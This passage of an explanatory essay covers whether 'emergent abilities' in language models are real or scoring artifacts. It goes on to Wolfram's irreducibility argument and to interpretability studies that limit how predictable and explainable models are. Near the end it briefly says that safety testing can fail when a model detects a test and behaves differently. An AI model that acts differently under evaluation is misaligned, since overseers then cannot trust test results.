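Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and called them emergent abilities. On a typical graph, the models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then do much better. Wei and colleagues called this a phase transition, a physics term for changes such as freezing.

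One of their examples shows that a model's failure can mislead researchers about what larger models of similar design can do. In the Word in Context test, a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but was larger, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

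### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$:

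| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as $p$ rises, while the score in the last column stays near zero and then rises quickly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model that answers correctly 0.1% of the time will score zero nine times out of ten, so it seems to lack the ability completely.

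The same calculation makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less sudden. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The largest model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the middle one, so the gain per doubling in size was no greater at the end than at the beginning. This estimate is rough because some answers have four digits and the digits are not independent.

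Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. On a question with four options, a model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 27% scores zero. If training moves the right option to 28% and the other three to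 24% each, the model scores full marks.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide small improvements, and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed flat. But they also pointed out that many jumps occur on tests that don't require a long answer. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold for each question, so the score on a whole test rises sharply only if the model crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring rule does not explain why that would happen.

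Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of "the whole" being "greater than the sum of its parts" in larger models. This claim goes beyond the experiments, which show that some scores improve smoothly under a different measure but did not test how the parts of a network work together.

### Replies to the scoring objection

Strict scoring is often what matters in practice. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task may be hardly more useful than one that cannot do it at all. Schaeffer and colleagues could accept this, since they claim that a smoother measure would let people anticipate the useful ability.

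A smoother measure may also be a worse one. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits scores them equally, although 22 is much closer to 21. Almost any task has some measure that rises smoothly, but it may not track progress on the task.

The most direct reply is to look for thresholds under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them repeatedly during training, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were two sets of exam questions and the same school mathematics problems in English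 and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

One of these tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. Du and colleagues rescored it and its Chinese counterpart using the probability a model gave to the right option, a measure with no built-in threshold. The scores still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

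They also tried the Brier score, one of the measures under which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen jumps disappear. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better, and it began to fall before the threshold. But the score can improve without any gain in knowledge if the model's probabilities simply become less confident. With four options, random guesses made with full confidence average 1.5, while giving every option 25% scores 0.75.

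Du and colleagues' result is good evidence that some thresholds are real. However, scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the graph has a bend rather than a jump. The 2.2 figure also applies only to their models, because the loss depends on the text and the method of dividing it into tokens.

Another reply is that supposedly emergent abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning*, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* after running more than 1,000 experiments. Chatbots can do many tasks without examples, but *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) explains that these are largely the same tasks that models can do when given examples. On this view, training a model to follow instructions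 teaches it to use in-context learning without examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that larger models are better at drawing on what they learned in pre-training but do not gain a new kind of behaviour.

This account may be right about where an ability comes from, but it still leaves a jump for researchers to explain. According to the account, in-context learning grows stronger as models get larger until, at some critical point, a model can do a particular task.

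### What a phase transition is

Physicists describe a phase transition using a *control parameter*, which the experimenter changes, and an *order parameter*, which measures the resulting structure. When water freezes, temperature is the control parameter. A suitable order parameter measures how regularly the directions between neighbouring molecules line up, and it is high in a crystal and low in a liquid.

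Transitions also become sharper in larger systems. A cluster of a few dozen molecules melts over a range of temperatures, while a cup of ice contains so many molecules that it seems to melt at a single temperature. In theory, only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp transition.

Even in a phase transition, the order parameter need not jump. As a magnet warms, its magnetism fades continuously and reaches zero at a definite temperature. The physicist McKenzie adds in the review *Emergence* (2025) that nobody has established that a discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

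Language models do not have an obvious control parameter. Krakauer and colleagues object that temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a model covers several, and Wei and colleagues themselves say that no single measure captures it. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher took similar amounts of computation to train, but Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters. Du and colleagues mention that a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. An ability therefore does not appear at a fixed model size.

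Training loss is a better candidate, since models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores in Du and colleagues' experiments. But developers can't set the loss directly, the way one sets a thermostat. If the comparison with physics were close, we might also expect the bend at a loss of 2.2 to be sharper in larger models, but the results for models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters lay on the same curve.

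A test score is not a good order parameter either, because it does not measure any structure that has formed. Lubana and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of an emergent ability. Performance on several tasks should improve together when the model learns a particular structure in its data that those tasks need.

### A threshold that can be calculated

To test this definition, Lubana and colleagues invented a small language with 900 things and people, 18,000 properties and rules about which properties each can have. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. They trained a transformer to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words.

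The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its ability to choose a verb that suited the subject and object went from almost nothing to nearly perfect, and soon afterwards it became much better at unscrambling and building sentences. At about 10,000 steps, it began to improve faster at matching things with descriptions such as "tall". Its accuracy on this task eventually reached 30% to 35%. Memorising the pairs it had seen could have produced at most about 20%, so it must have been working out pairs it had not seen.

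Lubana and colleagues explain this last change using *percolation*, the study of how separate links join into a large network. If a model is trained on the sentences "a man walks", "a lawyer walks" and "a man is tall", a chain of links leads from "lawyer" to "walks" to "man" to "tall", so the model can infer that a lawyer may be tall. With few links, most words belong to small separate groups and such chains are rare. As links are added at random, the groups merge, and past a certain point one group contains a large share of all the words.

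For $E$ things and $K$ properties, both large, this happens when the fraction of possible pairs with a link is about

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}.$$

The language had ten classes of things, each with 90 members and 1,800 properties of its own. Each class therefore had 162,000 possible pairs of a member and a property, and a large group begins to form when only about 400 of them, or 0.25%, are linked at random. The formula also predicts that four times as many properties would require twice as many links. In the experiments, the change came later when the language had more properties, and Lubana and colleagues report that their model predicts the shift.

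This is much closer to physics than a graph of test scores is. The density of links is the control parameter, the size of the largest group is the order parameter, and the transition becomes sharper as the number of words grows. The transition is continuous, since the largest group grows from almost nothing instead of appearing at full size. The researchers could calculate the threshold because they designed the language, but nobody has a comparable description of all the facts and skills in ordinary text.

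### Gradual learning behind a sudden result

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), researchers looked inside a network before, during and after a jump in ability. They taught a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

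The model soon got every practice sum right but still did badly on sums it had not seen, which shows that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the practice sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles. For numbers $a$ and $b$, its score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a sum of terms of the form

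$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network uses five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because with only one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998. With $k = 35$, the same answer gets −0.99, so adding the terms rules it out. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five components from its output, but improved slightly when they removed everything else instead.

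They could then go back and measure how much the network had relied on this method throughout training:

- **Up to pass 1,400**, the network memorised the practice sums and made no use of the five components.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400**, the method formed gradually, while the loss on the other sums stayed high.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000**, the network lost its memorised answers and its performance on the other sums suddenly improved.

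The training program constantly pulled all the weights towards zero, which favoured the general method because it needed smaller weights than memorising did. Without this pull or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to the general method.

The jump in accuracy was therefore real, but the method behind it had been forming for thousands of passes. The measurements could not have given warning of the jump, because the researchers needed the finished network to learn which five components to look for. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

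*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other researchers found different mechanisms for the same task under different training settings, but argues that these mechanisms share one abstract method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines multiplication in clock arithmetic, which networks had seemed to do in a messier way. It finds that the network uses a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does.

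Grokking also differs from the jumps that Wei and colleagues described. It happens while a single network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Lubana and colleagues used new examples at every step, which is closer to how language models are normally trained, so their network never had a separate stage of memorising the whole training set.

### Sudden learning of grammar

Sometimes the structure inside a network does form quickly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT fills in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "builds" and another to "ugly".

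These heads appeared almost entirely in a brief period between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, when BERT's loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, BERT became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same order of events in runs with different random starting weights, and the sudden changes remained when they used continuous measures.

To find out whether the heads mattered, they trained other copies of BERT with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. These copies never developed the same grasp of complex grammar, so the heads caused the later improvement, or were at least necessary for it. But suppressing the heads for only the first 3,000 training steps made BERT learn faster and better for a time, apparently because it had a chance to learn other useful strategies.

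Chen and colleagues compare this with a chess test in BIG-Bench, in which the model has to find a move that gives checkmate. Only large models could do this, but smaller models got steadily better at suggesting legal moves as they increased in size. An ability that depends on another may not appear until the other is good enough, and can then develop quickly.

### Luck and the size of a model

Graphs of ability against size usually show one model of each size, because training large models is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such graphs can be very misleading. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

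At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly failed. The probability that a model was in the successful group rose gradually with size. Suppose that successful models score 90% and the others 5%, and that the chance of success at three sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%. The average score rises from 22% to 48% to 73%, but anyone who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 5% to 90%.

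The grouping remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss, so strict scoring did not cause it. Not all of the change with size was gradual. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, while some models with three layers did. The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. A typical model succeeded only at a larger size, so the minimum would look too high on a graph with one model of each size.

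The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they made 80 versions of a model with half a billion parameters by replacing part of its last layers with random weights. They then trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, some versions learned to answer in the right format and others scored almost zero on MMLU. A model three times as large learned the format every time. This supports the idea that luck matters most near a threshold, though learning to answer with a letter is a modest ability.

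The effect of the seed is less surprising given how sensitive training is to the starting weights. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a study in which changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion made as much difference as replacing all of them. Havlík concludes that the dispute over scoring and thresholds is beside the point, because networks are emergent in the way other complex systems are, whatever their graphs look like. Even if that is so, it does not help predict what the next model will be able to do.

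### Forecasting abilities and overall progress

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula suggests that one could forecast a jump by finding a measure that improves smoothly in small models and extrapolating it. CSET notes that the researchers chose their measures after the jumps were known. Choosing a measure in advance is harder, especially for a complicated ability such as helping someone to plan an attack, which has no single right answer to divide into tokens.

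Forecasters have had mixed results. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021, participants greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much better.

Another method is to train small models directly on the task. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that the ability can then appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. This may give early warning of an ability, because if a small model learns a task easily with a little training, a larger one may manage without it. Zhao and colleagues' own results imply that a good forecast should give both the probability that a model will acquire the ability and how well it will perform if it does.

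Overall measures of progress are easier to extrapolate than individual abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale. A smooth rise in such an index would not show that individual abilities improve smoothly. If an index averaged 100 abilities, each of which went from absent to perfect at a different model size, every jump would raise the index by only one point. Ganguli and colleagues make a similar comparison with the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

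A jump in an index would be more informative, because many abilities would have to improve at once. This can happen when they depend on the same thing, as BERT's fall in loss shows. But released models differ in data and training methods as well as size, so a jump in an index of them might have nothing to do with scale.

### Consequences for the simple-rules argument

Many of the jumps reported in 2022 probably came from strict scoring, but the results on training loss, grammar and random seeds show that some thresholds are real. If real jumps are common, a sceptic can't argue that language models will never have an ability because no model so far has shown any sign of it. This helps the defensive use of the simple-rules argument but makes the predictive use harder, because if an ability can appear without warning, the simplicity of the rules gives no clue about which ability will appear,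 or when. Lubana and colleagues could calculate a threshold only because they knew what their model had to learn, and the networks on either side of the threshold had the same units and training objective.

If most abilities develop gradually, they are easier to forecast, but the forecasts come from extrapolating measurements of earlier models, such as the number of wrong digits in their sums, rather than from analogies with the Game of Life or an embryo. Gradual development would not weaken the defensive use of the argument, since a model that adds correctly has that ability however gradually it developed.

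## Whether complex systems can be predicted and explained

Forecasters can extrapolate a network's test scores without knowing how it works. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that nobody should expect a general account of how networks work, because they have too much in common with cellular automata. He agrees that simple rules can give a network rich abilities, but thinks the same richness makes the network impossible to explain.

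### Wolfram's argument

The argument relies on *computational irreducibility*, Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running it step by step. The swing of an ideal pendulum is reducible, since a short formula gives its position at any time. Rule 30 seems to be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. The argument is roughly this:

1. Even very simple programs often behave in complex ways, and much of this behaviour is computationally irreducible.
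2. Training does not build a mechanism for a task piece by piece. It searches through complex behaviours and keeps one that happens to work.
3. So a trained network usually works by an irreducible process.
4. An irreducible process has no short, general explanation.
5. So there will be no general account of how trained networks do what they do, and forcing a network to be understandable or predictable would make it less capable.

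Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were there and fitted together.

Wolfram says that every irreducible system still contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can predict without following every step, such as the flow of a gas. The smooth curves that developers see when they train large models may be another example. But he sees no guarantee that these pockets will include the things people want to know about a network.

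### Patterns that last exactly 50 steps

Wolfram's evidence comes from *rule arrays*, which are like one-dimensional cellular automata except that each cell can follow a different rule at each step. The choice of rule at each place corresponds to a weight in a neural network. Wolfram's main example uses two rules. Under Rule 4, a cell is black at the next step only if it is black now and both its neighbours are white. Under Rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three.

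The task was to find an array in which the pattern grown from one black cell lasts exactly 50 steps and then disappears. A program changed the rule at one random place, ran the array, and kept the change unless it took the lifetime further from 50. This was enough to solve the problem. Different runs found different solutions, most of them irregular with no visible plan.

There is also a simple solution. If every place follows Rule 4, a single black cell stays black forever. Using Rule 146 once, at that cell's position at step 50, turns the cell white and ends the pattern. Wolfram notes that random changes normally lead instead to a solution that nobody could explain so briefly.

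In another experiment, Wolfram built arrays of simple logic gates that implement the table for Rule 30. An array designed by hand was easy to follow but considerably larger than the ones that random changes produced. This somewhat supports the claim that understandable machinery is less efficient.

These systems are tiny, however. The ordinary neural network that Wolfram uses for comparison has about 100 parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. The 50-step task also doesn't favour orderly methods, because any pattern that dies out at the right step gets a perfect score and the array never has to handle a new case. A language model constantly has to handle new sums, so a general method of adding is more useful than a disorderly one that happens to work for particular cases.

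The results also depend on how the program searches. Wolfram tried a version that tested every possible single change and always made the best one. Starting from a uniform array, it reached the required lifetime by a route Wolfram calls very "mechanical", but it got stuck when the task was to compute a mathematical function. Gradient descent is more like this version than like random changes, and it can find orderly methods, as it did in the network that learned to do clock arithmetic by adding angles.

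### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Even a pattern that looks complicated may be reducible. Rule 90 looks disordered when it starts from a random row, but a short cut like the one that predicts it two steps ahead also predicts it 1,024 steps ahead. Wolfram expects the rule arrays to be irreducible because of a broader principle, but he has not proved that they are.

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, from *A New Kind of Science*, holds that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process that does not look obviously simple reaches it. If so, a computer used to predict such a process is no more sophisticated than the process itself, and has no general way to work out the result before the process produces it. The book's website, Wolfram Science, describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract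 fact and partly a definition. This makes it hard to test, because evidence cannot count against a definition.

In *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (2002), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the principle seemed to express the conventional wisdom in theoretical computer science. He doubted that it gave more insight than the field's standard methods. He also pointed out that tiny universal machines need their input in an extremely complicated form. A tiny program that could, say, multiply matrices given in the usual form would be surprising. Without such programs, the search for short programs just becomes an equally hopeless search for the right way to encode the input.

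Aaronson's review also contains a proof that a question about a universal rule can be easy to answer in most cases. The question is which starting rows of $n$ cells would produce a given row after $t$ steps of Rule 110. Each of the $2^n$ possible starting rows leads to exactly one of the $2^n$ possible final rows, so a final row has one starting row on average. Few final rows can have a great many, so a program can usually work backwards and keep a list of the possibilities. This method is fast for nearly all final rows, although it may be very slow for a few.

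Shalizi's *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity* is much harsher. Shalizi admits to not being neutral, since lawyers for Wolfram's company once threatened to sue over a paper Shalizi co-wrote. But the main objection is sound. Universal systems can all carry out the same computations, yet it does not follow that Rule 110 is as complex as anything in the universe. Every laptop is universal, and some of the programs it runs are easy to explain while others are not.

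Shalizi also warns against treating a toy model as an explanation. A cellular automaton that produces spots does not show how leopards get theirs or why polar bears have none. Similarly, a rule array that learns by finding tangles does not show that language models learn that way.

### Predicting an automaton by merging its cells

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), tested how much one can predict about an automaton without following every cell. They used this method:

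1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells.
2. Replace each block with a single coarse cell, in such a way that some different blocks become identical.
3. Look for a rule under which one step of the coarse cells always matches $N$ steps of the original automaton.

If $f$ is the original rule, $g$ the coarse rule and $P$ the replacement of blocks with coarse cells, then every starting row $a$ must satisfy

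$$P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).$$

Running the automaton and then merging the cells has to give the same result as merging the cells first and then running the coarse rule.

Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's arrays, produces patterns that look random. Merge its cells in threes, and make a coarse cell black only if all three of its cells are black. In this example, all the cells outside the picture start white:

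```
           original cells (1 = black)     coarse cells (# = black)

start      000 111 111 111 010 000        . # # # . .
step 1     001 011 111 110 001 000
step 2     010 001 111 101 010 100
step 3     101 010 111 000 000 010        . . # . . .
```

The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. This rule is easy to predict, because each stretch of black cells shrinks by one cell at both ends at every step. Rule 128 always gives the right answer for the coarse cells of Rule 146, since three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. A block of three cells is therefore completely black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were completely black at the start.

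The coarse row loses detail because a white coarse cell can stand for any of seven patterns. It does not distinguish 010 from 000, for example, although swapping one for the other can change the detailed pattern over an ever wider area. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this lost information *relevant* because it affects the original automaton's future, even though the coarse prediction does not need it. Some mergers lose only *irrelevant* information, which has no long-run effect. With Rule 110 and blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns in this way. The resulting automaton is just as complex as Rule 110, so the description is smaller but the behaviour is still not predictable.

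Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules of some kind for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour reversals. They did not know whether the method cannot work on these 16 or just needs more computing power.

The number 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the coarse rules give very little information. In a random row under Rule 146, one in eight three-cell blocks starts completely black. After three steps, only one in 512 is, and after six steps, one in 32,768. The coarse rule soon predicts an almost entirely white row, while the original automaton keeps producing complicated patterns that the coarse cells do not show.

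The prediction for Rule 110 is even less informative. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that it is trivial in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They group cells into blocks of five and make a coarse cell black only if its block is 01010. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so after one coarse step every coarse cell is white and stays white.

Trivial or not, this is a guarantee about a universal system. It is also easy to prove. Under Rule 110, a white cell can only come from 111, 100 or 000. Suppose that 01010 did appear, and consider its middle 0:

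- If the middle 0 came from 111, the 1 on its left must have come from 011. The 0 further left would then have come from 001 or 101, but both of these produce a 1.
- If the middle 0 came from 100 or 000, the 1 on its right must have come from 001. The 0 further right would then have come from 010 or 011, but both of these also produce a 1.

Rule 110 can carry out any computation, even though some features of its behaviour can be guaranteed. Wolfram's claim that guarantees reduce capability is therefore too broad. It holds for a guarantee about everything a system does, but not for every guarantee about one feature. It is difficult, however, to find guarantees that people care about.

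One universal automaton has a slightly more useful coarse rule. Albert and Culik designed it with 14 states per cell and left part of its rule table unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by leaving the cell unchanged, they could merge pairs of cells into four coarse states that never change. These coarse cells show only where three kinds of persistent structure are.

### What irreducibility rules out

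In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. One problem is that Wolfram never says precisely what counts as a faster prediction. For example, suppose a colony starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 1,048,575 additions to reach generation 20. Doubling the total takes 20 steps, and the formula $2^n$ gives the answer without going through the generations. Even without the formula, doubling would predict the result of the slow method long before it finished, so the lack of a formula does not make something unpredictable.

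More careful definitions also rule out less than they seem to. One relies on the fact that no single program can determine, for every starting row of a universal automaton, whether it will ever settle down. But different programs may give the right answer for large groups of starting rows. Another compares how quickly the number of steps each method needs grows as a process gets longer. The method with slower growth is guaranteed to be faster only in very long runs, so the other may be faster in the cases that matter. A third concerns problems that would take too long to solve exactly, but people often find good approximate answers to these.

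Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that prediction is a matter of degree. Suppose it rains on ten days, and two forecasters each predict rain on six of them and sunshine on the other four. One is 60% confident in every forecast and the other is 90% confident. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.48, which is better than the second's 0.66. No forecast of a real physical system is perfect, but people still call eclipses predictable.

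The difference between exact and approximate prediction is a problem for Bedau's weak emergence, which requires that a result can be derived only by simulation. If the derivation must be exact and complete, every physical system qualifies, and the word "emergent" doesn't distinguish some systems from others. If a good approximation is enough, irreducibility no longer shows that simulation is the only way to derive the result.

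This argument does not show that any particular system is predictable, and a good approximation is not always available. The next cell in Rule 30's centre column is either black or white, and no known short cut predicts it better than guessing, which is right half the time. A language model's behaviour can also be all-or-nothing, for example when an agent decides whether to delete a file. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a useful approximation exists.

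### A board inside a network

If Wolfram is right about trained networks, researchers who look inside them should find mostly tangled computation. One of the most closely studied examples is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT's training data consisted only of lists of moves, with no depiction of the board.

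Researchers use a *linear probe* to test whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board. For each square, the probe scores each possible state by taking a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. Early linear probes failed because researchers trained them to classify discs as black or white. The probes worked almost perfectly once researchers used "mine" and "yours" instead, because the network represents each disc relative to the player about to move.

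A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also have to change the representation and check whether the network's output changes. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, altered the network's internal numbers along the directions that the probes had found, to represent a different board position. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with almost no mistakes. The board is therefore a useful coarse description of the network, because researchers can predict what the network will do from a few dozen facts about squares.

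*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises an objection based on how the network works out the board. It reports many separate rules that each deal with a small part of the board. One rule might apply when a move to a particular square has just trapped two particular discs. The evidence could not rule out a single compact method as well, but the paper's best guess was that the network has only these separate rules. This fits part of Wolfram's picture, since the network seems to have ended up with whatever rules worked.

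A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* replied that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. With only eight layers, the network cannot go through a long game one move at a time. A collection of rules also differs from an irreducible process, because each rule may be easy to understand even if the full explanation is long.

Other networks seem to do more than this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess program. They found that it represents the best future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

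### Tracing a language model's computations

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku turns a prompt into an answer. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, drew a diagram of which internal features affected which others, and tested the diagram by changing features in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

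Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined how the same model predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited length. This is harder than it looks, because the model receives tokens rather than individual letters. If a line can hold 50 characters and already has 46, the model has to work out that a next word needing six won't fit in the remaining four, and start a new line. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve. Attention heads rotate this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line length. The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word. It learned this method through gradient descent, without anyone designing it, but people can still understand it.

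These explanations cover only a small part of what language models do. The 2025 tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short, simple prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. In its summary of this work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic acknowledges that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

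According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026 found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and much more automatic processing underneath. If so, researchers could come to understand Claude's deliberate reasoning fairly well while most of its computation remained obscure.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether strengthening the feature will change the model's behaviour. Researchers could use this to tell in advance which features are worth changing, even without a full explanation of the model.

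### Exact prediction

Anyone who has a model's weights can predict its answer to a given prompt exactly by running a copy with the same random choices. Irreducibility would only mean that there is no faster way, which matters little when a run takes seconds or minutes.

The main difficulty in predicting a language model's behaviour is the number of possible prompts. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, so developers can run only a tiny share of them. An agent that browses the web is even harder to predict, because its later inputs depend on what other people and programs do.

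Certainty about all prompts would require a proof like the one about 01010 and Rule 110. Irreducibility does not rule out such proofs, but they need an exact statement of what the model must never do. "Never produce this sequence of tokens" is exact, and a developer can enforce it with a simple filter. Nobody knows how to turn the inexact rule "Never mislead the user" into a statement about weights.

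### Statistical prediction

Statistical prediction doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism. Scaling laws forecast a model's average loss, and a test can estimate how often it makes mistakes. If a model gets 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions wrong, its true error rate on questions of that kind is probably between about 1% and 3%. This holds whether the model uses a simple method or a complicated one that can't be simplified.

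Estimates of a model's behaviour from test conversations are weak for rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. The estimates can also fail when the questions change, or when the model behaves differently because it detects a test. Knowing the mechanism would help, because it could show which new situations are likely to cause trouble.

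Choosing better categories of behaviour may also improve statistical predictions. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) proposes breaking down the behaviour of language models into categories that explain their performance across many tasks. For instance, a tendency to copy phrases from the prompt might help a model write summaries but hurt its creative writing. Measuring that tendency would then help researchers predict the model's performance on both tasks.

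### Explanation

Wolfram's strongest claim, that training finds processes without identifiable mechanisms, is not true of all networks. People can state and test explanations of how one network does clock arithmetic, how OthelloGPT represents the board and how Claude decides where to break lines, and none of these explanations required a theory of everything the network does.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Researchers tend to study behaviour that looks explainable, so their successes may be the pockets of reducibility that Wolfram expected. Most of a large model's computation could consist of a vast number of small rules, or of something with no useful summary. In the first case, researchers could still explain the computation bit by bit, perhaps with the help of AI systems.

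Better tools should help decide between these views. If researchers can explain a steadily growing share of randomly chosen prompts, and their explanations correctly predict what happens when they change the model, that will count against Wolfram. If the share stays near a quarter however much effort they put in, Wolfram's view will look much more plausible.

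## When the analogy supports a prediction about AI

Anyone who uses the simple-rules argument to predict that a neural network will have some ability is arguing by analogy with cellular automata, embryos and evolution. Some arguments by analogy are very good and others are worthless, and philosophers have long tried to explain the difference.

### What an argument by analogy needs

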